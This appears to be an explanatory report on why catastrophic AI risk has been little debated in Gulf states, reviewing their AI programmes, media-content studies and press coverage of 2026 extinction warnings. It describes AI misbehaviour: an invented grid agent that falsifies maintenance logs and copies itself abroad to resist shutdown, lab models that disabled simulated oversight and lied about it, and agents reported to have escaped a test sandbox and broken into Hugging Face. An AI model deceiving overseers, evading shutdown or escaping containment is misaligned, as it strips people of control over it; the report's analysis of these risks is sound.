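# Why catastrophic AI risk has been so little debated in the Gulf

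## What would a Gulf debate about catastrophic AI risk look like?

The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional bloc founded in 1981: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They have about 60 million people between them. All six are monarchies that built their modern economies on oil and gas, and over the past decade the richest of them have invested a good part of the proceeds in artificial intelligence. Over the same period, researchers elsewhere have debated whether AI might one day escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. There has been little such debate in the Gulf. Newspapers there have reported the warnings, most visibly in September 2026, but few people have publicly asked what they mean for the data centres and AI models that their own governments are paying for.

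### Six monarchies and their AI programmes

The American organisation Freedom House grades countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. Its 2026 reports *Saudi Arabia*, *United Arab Emirates*, *Qatar*, *Kuwait*, *Bahrain* and *Oman* rate all six states "Not Free", the lowest category.

| State | Who holds power | Freedom House score | Main AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | An absolute monarch; no elected officials at national level | 9 | SDAIA, Humain |
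| Bahrain | A monarch; elections to the lower house are not competitive | 12 | None of comparable size |
| UAE | Seven hereditary rulers, with Abu Dhabi's in the lead; no parties | 18 | G42, MGX, Technology Innovation Institute, MBZUAI |
| Oman | A hereditary sultan | 24 | None of comparable size |
| Qatar | A hereditary emir; no parties | 25 | Qai |
| Kuwait | The Sabah family; no parliament since 2024 | 30 | None of comparable size |

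Until 2024, when it was dissolved, Kuwait had an elected parliament that challenged the government more than any other in the Gulf, a recent change that the country's score doesn't show. The word "public" is also ambiguous, because most residents of the UAE and Qatar are foreigners. In Qatar, Freedom House notes, they have no political rights. The state therefore doesn't expect to consult many of the people who live beside these AI projects.

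Saudi Arabia's two main AI bodies are the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) and Humain, the state's AI company. SDAIA, founded in 2019, both regulates and promotes AI, according to *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, a survey by Rasanah, a research institute in Riyadh. Humain builds data centres and develops Allam, an Arabic language model. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) also lists a chatbot and a line of computers among its products.

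The UAE's AI bodies are based in Abu Dhabi. G42 is an AI company under Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment company that G42 formed with a state wealth fund, aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government laboratory best known for its Falcon language models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) trains graduate students. Qatar followed in December 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund launched Qai, a national AI infrastructure company.

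The other three states are well behind. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, notes that Kuwait had no national AI strategy until 2024, although its wealth is comparable to its neighbours'. Rasanah estimates that Oman put about $156 million into AI projects between 2021 and 2024. Alexander also finds no joint Gulf policy on AI, so there are six programmes to ask about and no common body that could answer for them.

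The sums in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are far larger. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest of its kind outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, compares the campus's electricity demand to New York City's. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion and has OpenAI among its partners. Builders have finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, whereas the whole kingdom had 467 megawatts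 of data-centre capacity in early 2026, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Most of the planned capacity in both countries does not exist yet, so a debate held now could still affect what gets built and on what terms.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This could result from misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, from an accident in a setting where failure is deadly, or from people losing control of an AI system.

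Loss of control needs the most explaining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that followed from the first AI safety summit in 2023, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It sets three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or evading shutdown. It must have a tendency to use that ability, most likely because it is "misaligned", meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

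An invented case shows how the conditions fit together. A Gulf utility puts an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, in charge of its power grid and desalination plants. The developers trained the agent to keep supply steady and scored it on hours without interruption, so every shutdown for inspection lowers its score. The utility has also given it authority to run code and rent computing power. The agent begins to file clean maintenance logs regardless of the machinery's condition, and it copies itself to servers abroad. Months later, engineers discover that the logs are false and order a shutdown, but the copies keep issuing commands. The engineers can now only cut off the plants themselves, which supply the cities' drinking water, in a summer when the temperature reaches fifty degrees. Nobody wanted harm, but the developers gave the agent a slightly wrong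 goal and the utility gave it permissions that a busy utility might well grant.

Parts of the story have already happened in laboratories. In a February 2026 assessment, Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues concluded that no current system could combine such behaviours reliably or keep working alone for long enough to pose the danger. That conclusion will date quickly, because the length of task that agents could finish unaided had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and has kept growing after the assessment.

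Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The process may also be hard to see while it happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual loss of control as more likely than a sudden one, and a gradual loss would give journalists no one event to report. A Gulf debate would not have to settle these disputes, and someone who explains why they find the whole idea far-fetched would be taking part as much as someone who is frightened.

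Most public worry about AI concerns other harms, such as biased decisions, leaks of personal data, fraud with faked voices and lost jobs, so a newspaper can write about the dangers of AI every week without discussing catastrophic risk. Many of these other harms are happening now. Bengio and colleagues cover fraud and job loss in separate chapters and leave bias and privacy to other assessments. The practical difference is whether people can still put things right. A bank can refund a customer and a ministry can retrain a clerk, but in a true loss of control people would no longer have the means to correct the harm. Scale also matters, so an AI-assisted attack that left a country without power for weeks would count as catastrophic, but an AI-assisted theft from one bank would not.

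Data centres in the Gulf have been attacked, but that danger is different from catastrophic AI risk, which is about the harm that AI systems, or the people using them, might do to everyone else. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Emirati officials have since considered spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, putting some of it underground and adding air defences, according to sources cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

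### Relayed warning, local commentary, domestic challenge

Talk of catastrophic risk can appear in the Gulf at three levels, and the demands on whoever publishes it differ greatly between them. The headlines below are all invented.

A relayed warning is a news report that passes on a foreign expert's alarm without local comment, such as "AI could wipe out humanity, says former lab researcher". Such a story contains nothing about Oman, and an editor in Muscat can take it from a news agency in minutes without anyone in the country having to form a view.

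Local commentary begins when a writer, scholar or official based in the Gulf offers an opinion on AI risk. A Kuwaiti columnist might write "Why I have stopped laughing at the AI doomsayers", and a rival might answer with "The extinction scare is Silicon Valley marketing". Both articles would count. These writers now have a position to defend, but the companies they criticise are still American or Chinese.

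A domestic challenge is public questioning of a Gulf government's or state company's own AI programme on grounds of risk. An example would be "Who can switch off Humain's agents? The company should publish its tests." Complaints about the cost of data centres or the water they use don't count, and neither do most complaints about surveillance. Zalayat gives a borderline case. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the UAE a "regulatory sandbox", a place to try out AI rules under controlled conditions, and critics objected that this ignored possible human rights abuses. If a writer in Dubai had objected that a sandbox might let a dangerous system out, that would have been a domestic challenge.

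American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The debate about its risks therefore belongs partly in the United States and China, and it would be unfair to expect Gulf columnists to write about Humain as if it were OpenAI. But the Gulf states are involved in frontier AI in other ways, and each raises its own question.

- As hosts, they house the computers. If a model at Stargate UAE began to behave dangerously, would the American tenant or the Emirati landlord have the authority to cut it off?
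- As shareholders, they help to pay for the race. MGX co-founded Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States, and Qatar has invested in Anthropic. Do they use their stakes to ask about safety?
- As customers, they decide what AI may touch. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will have the capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models. What will those models have permission to do?
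- As developers, Saudi and Emirati bodies have released open models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. What tests come before release?

People can ask these questions without believing that catastrophe is near. A parliamentary committee or a specialist reporter would ask similar ones about a nuclear plant.

Lack of information at the top cannot explain why so few people ask these questions. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both nominated members of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues on their report, and G42 and Humain were among the companies that reviewed it. Reviewers need not accept a report's conclusions, but people at both companies had the chance to read the pages on loss of control. Gulf governments have also signed declarations on AI safety at international summits. The region spends heavily on AI, and the technology is part of ordinary life in the UAE, where more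 than half of working-age people use it, a share that only Singapore approaches.

Part of the reason may be how much the rulers have staked on AI. Zalayat quotes the Saudi finance minister as saying "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data", so doubts about AI are also doubts about what comes after oil. That could well deter a domestic challenge. It explains much less about the other levels, because a columnist in Riyadh can question OpenAI without questioning any Saudi plan, and an editor can print a foreign scientist's warning without questioning anyone. Each level may have its own causes. Countries may also differ, because Kuwait had a combative parliament until two years ago while Saudi Arabia has never had an elected one, and because Oman has no Humain to criticise. A statement about Gulf newspapers that was true in the spring of 2026 may no longer have been true by that October.

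## How did Gulf media cover AI before September 2026?

Gulf newspapers wrote a great deal about AI before September 2026, mostly in a favourable tone, though some reported Western warnings as early as 2023. Several research teams have studied the tone, themes or rhetoric of this coverage, but none published a figure for how many Gulf articles discussed extinction or loss of control. The baseline therefore has to come from studies of other questions.

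### The tone of the English-language press

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed the largest sample, 8,924 English-language articles that had AI as a central topic. They were dated between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 and came from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The three Middle Eastern outlets are all in the Gulf: The National, an Abu Dhabi daily (638 articles), Gulf News in Dubai (376), and Al Jazeera English, which Qatar funds (225).

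Piper and Pearman had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce that sentence to at most three keywords. They counted an article as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of thirteen that included "risk", "safety", "ethics" and "privacy". The models also classified each article's portrayal of AI as positive, neutral or negative. Human readers who checked a sample found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings agreed only loosely.

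The Gulf outlets, two Emirati dailies and a Qatari broadcaster, were less cautionary about AI than the North American outlets but more so than the Chinese and Indian papers. The published regression coefficients imply that a little under half of the Gulf outlets' AI articles contained a cautionary keyword, compared with nearly six in ten in North America and about four in ten in the Chinese and Indian papers.

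Tone made the larger difference. About a third of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with roughly 15% in the Gulf outlets. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the Gulf's gap with North America disappeared (its coefficient shrank from −0.454 to −0.019, too small to tell from zero), while the Chinese and Indian gaps only narrowed. Gulf outlets that ran negative stories about AI tended to draw the same sort of lesson from them as North American outlets did, but they ran fewer such stories.

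The positive tone of Gulf coverage of AI probably partly reflects how Gulf media cover news in general. In a comparison set of 4,000 articles on other subjects, 41% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 15 to 25% in the other regions. *Analyzing the newspapers coverage of sustainable development goals in UAE* found that Emirati reporting on the environment and the economy was also mostly positive and emphasized achievements more than challenges.

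Adjusting for tone also removes some of the measured caution. Piper and Pearman's published tone prompt is about how the story represents AI, so an article about dangerous AI would be rated negative for the same reason it was rated cautionary. A bigger problem for this report's question is that the keyword list does not separate catastrophe from everyday harms. An article on leaked patient records would score for "privacy" just as one on human extinction would score for "risk".

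A much smaller comparison, by Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* classified 44 stories by tone and by frame, the angle from which a story presents its subject. Ten came from Al Jazeera English, 15 from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA and 19 from CNN, all published before the team submitted the paper in October 2024. Al Jazeera English and CNA commonly framed AI as a matter of economic development and competitiveness, in a neutral tone, while CNN favoured ethics and a negative tone. But all 44 stories were about AI in journalism, so the ten from Al Jazeera English are weak evidence of how it would cover an extinction warning.

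### A figure of 9% that leaves out the Gulf

One statistic seems to show that Middle Eastern readers were hearing more about extinction from AI than Americans were, which would contradict the picture of an untroubled press. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied news from 27 countries and found existential risk, defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, in 9.0% of the Middle Eastern articles that described some harm from AI. Only Europe matched that share. The worldwide figure was 7.24%, and the North American one was 6.7%.

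The sample includes no Gulf newspapers. According to the appendix, its "Middle East" articles come only from Israel (1,373) and Turkey (115). The 9.0% figure therefore mostly describes Israel's English-language press and is not evidence about the Gulf.

The global study by Allaham and colleagues included no Gulf outlets. They began with 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, which they found by searching a news database for 41 AI terms. They kept only outlets on a list of national news sites, then removed any that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating website, had called questionable or had not placed on a left-to-right scale of political bias. They lost about three-quarters of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853. Language alone can't explain the absence of Gulf outlets, because Piper and Pearman found more than 1,200 English-language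 articles on AI in just three of them. The political bias filter may well have removed some, since a left-to-right rating poorly suits monarchies without party politics.

GPT-4o summarised 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles and sorted them into categories. Measured against 1,060 impacts that two of the researchers had sorted by hand, its average F1 score was 0.60. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and 1.0 is perfect.) It classified existential risk more accurately, with a score of 0.84. It found 95% of the true cases, and three-quarters of those it flagged were correct. The score was this high even though the published prompt mistakenly defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, wording that evidently belongs to the category of ethical risks. Presumably the model relied on the category's name.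 However, if Israeli and Turkish articles passed the later filters at the average rate, the regional figure of 9.0% amounts to only about fifty articles in almost three years.

In the worldwide results, half of the articles on AI's harms dealt with societal risks such as job losses and disinformation, and a third with legal risks such as breaches of privacy. Extinction was a minor subject nearly everywhere. A Gulf newspaper that mentioned it in one of every fourteen articles about harm would have been ordinary, so rare mentions in the Gulf would not by themselves be a sign of suppression.

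### Saudi headlines and Arabic broadcasters

There is less research on Arabic-language coverage. In *AI Discourse Dynamics in Arabic Media*, Alasmari (2024) collected 163 headlines about AI published in 2023 on the websites of four Saudi newspapers, Okaz, Al-Eqtisadiah, Asharq Al-Awsat and Alwatan. Alasmari classified them by how they tried to persuade readers, and a second researcher checked the coding. About 54% appealed to reason, for instance by citing a statistic, 34% to emotion and 12% to authority. Metaphor was the most common figure of speech, but the counts of these figures are unreliable because the paper's table lists 45 cases of irony and a passage beside it gives five.

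This scheme has no category for risk, which limits its use here. The headline "Artificial intelligence will eliminate 80% of jobs" counts as an appeal to reason because it contains a number. Alasmari suggests that appeals to reason helped build trust in AI by presenting its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about job losses.

The quoted Saudi headlines include gloomy predictions about work, a claim that ChatGPT diagnoses emergency patients as well as doctors do, a warning about fraud, and the boardroom dispute at OpenAI. Headline writers did not avoid bad news about AI, but nearly all of the news came from abroad. The only clearly Saudi setting among the examples is a book fair in Jeddah, where specialists wondered whether AI could produce a children's book.

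*News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), a conference paper, compares the topics, frames and sources in four broadcasters' Arabic coverage of AI between 30 April and 30 October 2023. The broadcasters were the BBC, CNBC, Germany's DW and Al Jazeera, the only one that belongs to a Gulf state. All four focused more on single events than on the wider context, and more on what AI means for individuals than for society. Al Jazeera made the most use of positive frames, such as economic progress and AI as a personal assistant. The BBC accounted for most of the negative frames, mainly ethics and the replacement of humans.

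The choice of sources may matter more than the frames. Among the outlets studied, Al Jazeera and CNBC relied most on people from industry, while DW and the BBC relied most on AI scientists. Scientists gave many of the warnings in 2023, so a newsroom that mostly spoke to companies had fewer chances to hear them. It could still have heard some, since some company heads also issued warnings that spring. The size of these differences is uncertain because the published abstract gives no percentages for them and doesn't state the number of articles.

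### Which warnings got through

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. It also published the letter in Arabic, including the passage about grave risks to society and humanity, so Gulf editors did not need to have it translated.

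The National, Abu Dhabi's main English-language daily, covered the letter within a week. Its article *Elon Musk joins tech leaders in call for pause* (2023) simply relays the warning, quoting the letter's demand for safety protocols and its phrase about a "dangerous race" towards unpredictable models, and mentioning its call for new regulators. The article ends on a lighter note, with a fake picture of Musk holding hands with the head of General Motors.

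Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI reached Saudi readers in Arabic. Hinton, a computer scientist whom journalists call the "godfather of AI", left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. At least three of the headlines that Alasmari quotes are about the "godfather". In English translation, one says that he has resigned because of the risks, and another tells readers to beware because "it's scary". The third, in which he pleads, "It will surpass us and dominate", put a warning about loss of control in a Saudi newspaper three years before the wave of September 2026. A further headline reports that the White House was discussing AI's risks with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three Hinton headlines relay warnings, and the White House headline relays news about one.

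It is harder to establish how widely Arabic media reported the next warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the content studies counts reports of the statement in Gulf newspapers. The study of the four Arabic broadcasters covers the right months, but its categories are too broad to show whether Al Jazeera carried the story. At least one Arabic paper in the Gulf probably did, given the famous signatories, but this is a guess, so the statement's level of coverage remains open.

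The same goes for the statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost everything, until scientists agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. The only systematic evidence here comes from CARMA, a Dubai-based media-monitoring company that writes for public relations departments. CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Its findings suggest that Gulf editors took AI's risks less seriously than editors elsewhere. Fear of losing human control grew during the year to become the leading reason for distrust of AI in coverage worldwide, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Yet only about 40% of coverage in the Middle East and Africa portrayed AI's risks as medium or high in impact,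 compared with nearly 60% in Europe. Saudi media concentrated on automation, decision-making tools and investment, and treated the risks as low to medium.

Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated the exercise for CARMA with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. Media in the Middle East and Africa again rated the risks low to medium, and those in the UAE led the region in presenting AI as a transformation. Worldwide, cybercrime and misinformation had by then overtaken the loss of human oversight as the gravest risks in the coverage, so losing control of AI was getting relatively little attention everywhere in the months before September 2026. The Gulf findings need some caution. The average market contributed only about 130 articles, and a sentence about Saudi Arabia and the UAE still contains the phrase "depending on your full dataset", which looks like a leftover from drafting.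 CARMA also groups the Gulf with Egypt, Jordan and the rest of Africa in its regional figures, and it gives no count for the superintelligence statement.

There is little evidence of local commentary from these years. One of Alasmari's headlines is about whether "we" are ready for personal AI agents, which sounds like a column by someone in the region, but the headline alone doesn't show who wrote the piece or whether it covered more than convenience and privacy. The studies contain no examples of local criticism of the region's AI projects. There was less to criticize in 2023 than there is now, since the Abu Dhabi campus was still two years away. But the Technology Innovation Institute was already giving away its Falcon models, so a columnist could have asked about testing.

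Emirati columnists were in any case used to writing about international issues. *Examining opinion journalism in the United Arab Emirates national press* (Tahat, Mansoori and colleagues, 2024) analysed a random sample of 560 opinion articles published in two leading newspapers in 2022 and found that 67% dealt with such issues. Most of the articles appeared before ChatGPT was released, so they are evidence of the columnists' habits but not of their views on AI. A column on the dangers of OpenAI would have fitted those habits much more easily than one on the dangers of the Emirati company G42.

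## What happened when the extinction warnings of September 2026 reached Gulf newspapers?

Gulf newspapers carried the warnings within about a day, and columnists in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain were writing about them within two weeks. The columnists discussed legal liability, Satan, and the decline of human judgement. None of the 17 articles in a sample from September and October 2026 questioned a Gulf government's own AI programme, although the sample is too small to prove that nobody did.

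### What the researchers said

The alarm had two causes, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become a Danger to Humanity?* (2026), the fullest account in the sample. The earlier one was a break-in in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. The agents found a flaw in an outside supplier's software, used it to get online, and targeted Hugging Face's database for confidential information that could help them in the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. When other companies checked their own testing, Anthropic and Meta also found intrusions they had not known about. In late July, more than a thousand employees of the big AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow development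 down.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In a social media post on 8 September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low but worried about what would happen if the technology soon began to improve itself.

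Coxon's posts had drawn more than 170 million views by 14 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word letter in favour of slowing down. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and warned that, if abilities kept accelerating without adequate safeguards, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned with human priorities could in principle take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

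The warnings from Geoffrey Hinton that reached Saudi readers in 2023 were mostly about what future systems might do. In September 2026 reporters had a break-in, a resignation and a percentage, which were easier to report as news.

### In the news pages

The Saudi site Akhbaar24 was the quickest in the sample to cover the warnings. *Researchers: AI Is Slipping Out of Control and Threatening Human Lives* (2026) appeared on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, under the newsroom's own Riyadh byline. It named both researchers, gave Hubinger's figure and reported Coxon's criticism of the two companies. It ran in the technology section, among stories about Apple's first folding iPhone and a speedometer disappearing from Android's maps.

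The warning reached the UAE the next morning, when Emarat Al Youm ran *Famous Researcher* (2026) in its lifestyle section. The full headline predicted the possible extinction of the "human race" within ten years, but the story was more careful. It included Hubinger's view that current models pose a low risk and noted that he had not explained in detail how AI would kill everyone. The paper credited the story to its own website, but at least some of the material is foreign, since the quotations from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and United Nations adviser who was "shocked" by the posts, come from BBC interviews.

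In Kuwait, the coverage clearly came from abroad. Al-Anba published *Is AI Slipping Out of Human Control?* (2026) on 15 September in a section of its website that carries BBC News Arabic. The summary mentions the specialists' warnings, the politicians who played them down, and a coming UN Security Council session on the subject. Kuwaiti readers got a balanced account of the dispute, but Al-Anba's own staff didn't write it.

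Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned daily for readers across the Arab world, covered the subject several times. On 14 September the technology section of its English edition ran *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026), about whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether the companies were doing enough to prevent it. The English edition published *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026) a day later. Judging only by their style, both may be news-agency copy. The Arabic edition was more sceptical. The summary of its *Can AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (2026), from 18 September, describes the scenarios involving pandemics, robots and nuclear weapons as hypotheses beyond AI's current abilities.

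Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business daily, explained the danger most fully. Its article of 20 September covered deliberate misuse, systems that develop goals of their own, and systems that do damage because the people instructing them rarely spell out everything they take for granted. It illustrated the last of these with Yoshua Bengio's example of an army that relies on a slightly misaligned system for decisions about nuclear weapons. It also reported that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at up to 20%, and that Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going very badly.

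A Saudi businessman who read those passages of the article would have understood the case for worrying about loss of control about as well as most newspaper readers in London or New York. So the silence about Gulf programmes can't be due only to a lack of explanation in Arabic. But both the alarm and the rebuttal were American. Nearly everyone in the article works in North America, and the newspaper linked to related stories about Google's disclosure that its Gemini model had broken into other systems, the head of Nvidia dismissing the idea of an AI apocalypse by 2030, and a poll in which Donald Trump offered new names for artificial intelligence.

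Okaz, another Saudi daily, covered the Security Council session of 23 September in its "variety" section, an unusual place for such news. *Will the Machine Outrun Its Makers?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the council that AI might advance too fast for people to follow or to intervene. Altman also argued that nobody should build a system without strong evidence that it will stay under human control. The article explained "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and cautioned that today's models do not yet develop themselves entirely without people.

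The magazine Al Majalla, which belongs to the same Saudi publishing group as Akhbaar24, gave the subject the most prominence. It put the question on the cover of its September issue, *Artificial Intelligence... Will It Wipe Out Humanity?* Its article on the subject, *Will AI Wipe Out Humans?* (2026), opens by suggesting that the greater danger may be the race that drives people to develop AI without pause. The issue's business section has an article on the race among countries and companies to build data centres. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both in that race. The two articles, under separate headings, therefore contained the material for a question about the Gulf's own part in the danger.

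Of these nine items, six ran under technology (or science and technology), one under lifestyle, one under "variety" and one in a section for the BBC. None ran as national news. This is weak evidence of how seriously editors took the subject, because a European newspaper might well have filed the same stories under technology. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the leading American companies had proposed to slow their work voluntarily, and OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE. A business editor in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could therefore have asked what a slower OpenAI would mean for the data centres under construction, without taking any position on extinction. That question does not appear in the headline or summary of any of the nine items.

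### Three local columnists

The Gulf press had already relayed a warning in 2023. Local commentary is much harder to find in the earlier record, but the 2026 warnings drew four columns of it from three writers.

Firas Trabulsi's 17 September column in Okaz, *A Witness from Her Own People Has Testified* (2026), takes its title from the Quran's story of Joseph, in which a member of the accuser's household gives the evidence that clears Joseph. Arabic speakers use the phrase for testimony that carries extra weight because of who gives it. In the column, the witness is Amodei. Trabulsi writes that you can answer an opponent of AI by saying he fears the future, and a politician or a doctor by saying he doesn't understand the technology. Neither answer works against the head of a company that makes some of the world's most advanced models and doesn't want to stop.

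This is a reasonable argument for listening, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. Insiders know more, though a chief executive may also have commercial reasons to describe his product as immensely powerful. Trabulsi relies on Amodei only briefly. He dismisses talk of evil machines as the language of films and worries instead that a system's abilities may grow faster than the limits people have set on it. Once AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks, he argues, people need to ask what the system can do, who gave it permission, and who will stop it if it goes too far, as well as whether its answers are right.

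He then turns to the law. For centuries courts have looked for an act, a person who committed it, a harm, and a causal link between them. But an AI agent given a general goal may make dozens of smaller decisions on its own while pursuing it. Trabulsi asks who is liable if harm follows: the developer who built the model, the company that offered it, the user who chose the goal but not the means, or the body that gave the agent wider powers than it should have. Perhaps each contributed to the harm. He wants laws in place before the harm occurs this time, though he adds that nothing so far proves a catastrophe is close.

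Trabulsi's questions are very close to those a domestic challenge would include. "The body that gave the agent wider powers" could be a Saudi ministry, and a resident of Abu Dhabi might ask the operators of Stargate UAE "who will stop it?" Trabulsi doesn't name a body or country. Doing so would have made the column more specific but hardly changed its reasoning. Liability is also of limited use, because after a true loss of control there may be nobody left to sue. In that case, only the part of his proposal that takes effect beforehand would help.

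Hassan al-Shamrani (2026), also writing in Okaz, concluded on 11 October in *Will AI Wipe Out Humanity?* that people may be worrying about the wrong thing. The article draws on a *Rolling Stone* essay by Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, who argues that the industry's preoccupation with extinction has pushed aside problems closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs, disinformation, biased algorithms, effects on children and environmental harm from data centres. Many researchers in AI ethics share this objection to the subject of catastrophic risk.

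Al-Shamrani accepts only part of it. He agrees that there is a wide gap between theoretical possibilities and harms that have already occurred, but he refuses to choose between them. He thinks each risk should get research and preparation in proportion to the evidence for it. He himself fears that people will gradually surrender their ability to think, choose and decide. He pictures a generation that gets used to ready-made answers before it learns to ask questions.

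Al-Shamrani presents this loss of judgement as an alternative to the extinction scenario, but the two are more closely related than they seem. If loss of control comes gradually, as some safety researchers expect, it may happen because people hand over one decision after another until nobody remembers how to take them back. A society that had lost its judgement in the way he describes would struggle to notice a misbehaving system, let alone correct it. Unfortunately, nobody seems to have put this to him in print.

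Fawzia Rashid, who writes the column "A Changing World" in the Bahraini daily Akhbar Al-Khaleej, was the most alarmed of the three. *AI and the Most Dangerous Stage for Humanity!* (2026), published on 21 September, treats extinction as a real prospect. She begins with Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist who warned in 1995 against assuming that AI thinks as people do. She then turns to systems that evade human oversight, a warning by King Charles about risks to human existence, and the researchers at Anthropic. She is especially scornful of Elon Musk because he warns against a technology whose development he supports, and she asks him what use his warnings are.

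Rashid blames economic and technological incentives, as many safety researchers do, but she departs from her sources by also blaming a "satanic system" whose aim is for machines to control people. She writes that the harshest consequence may be extinction, and that it looks deliberate.

Her column of 6 October, *The Age of Deception* (2026), develops the idea. Its title plays on the name of the Dajjal, the great deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Islamic tradition. Rashid writes that God honoured human beings above the rest of creation. She says some AI developers worship Satan and want to challenge God by building something superior, and to take control of the free will He gave people. She supports technology that serves humanity and holds that everything remains in God's hands, whatever the developers believe. She writes as a newspaper columnist, not for any religious authority.

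Unlike Hubinger, Rashid believes that somebody intends the outcome, whereas safety researchers who worry about misalignment describe one that nobody wants. This matters in practice because better testing and a working off-switch are sensible remedies for a mistake but rather weak ones against a satanic plot. Blaming a hidden enemy also draws attention away from ordinary participants, such as the investors who finance the companies and the governments that host their computers. But one part of Rashid's argument does not depend on a plot. She expects the insiders' warnings to have no effect because companies and great powers are competing too hard to stop, which is very close to Al Majalla's point about the race.

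All three columnists were responding to people in the West: Trabulsi to Amodei, al-Shamrani to Chowdhury, and Rashid to Musk and a British king. Trabulsi rejects talk of evil machines, al-Shamrani thinks extinction gets too much attention, and Rashid sees a plan to bring it about. These differences could have started a good argument, but the sample contains no replies between them.

### Opinion from outside the Gulf

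Majid Rafizadeh wrote two columns about superintelligence that autumn for the Saudi daily Arab News. He is an Iranian-American political scientist who has spent his career in the United States, so his columns are evidence of what a Saudi newspaper was willing to print, but not of what people in the Gulf thought.

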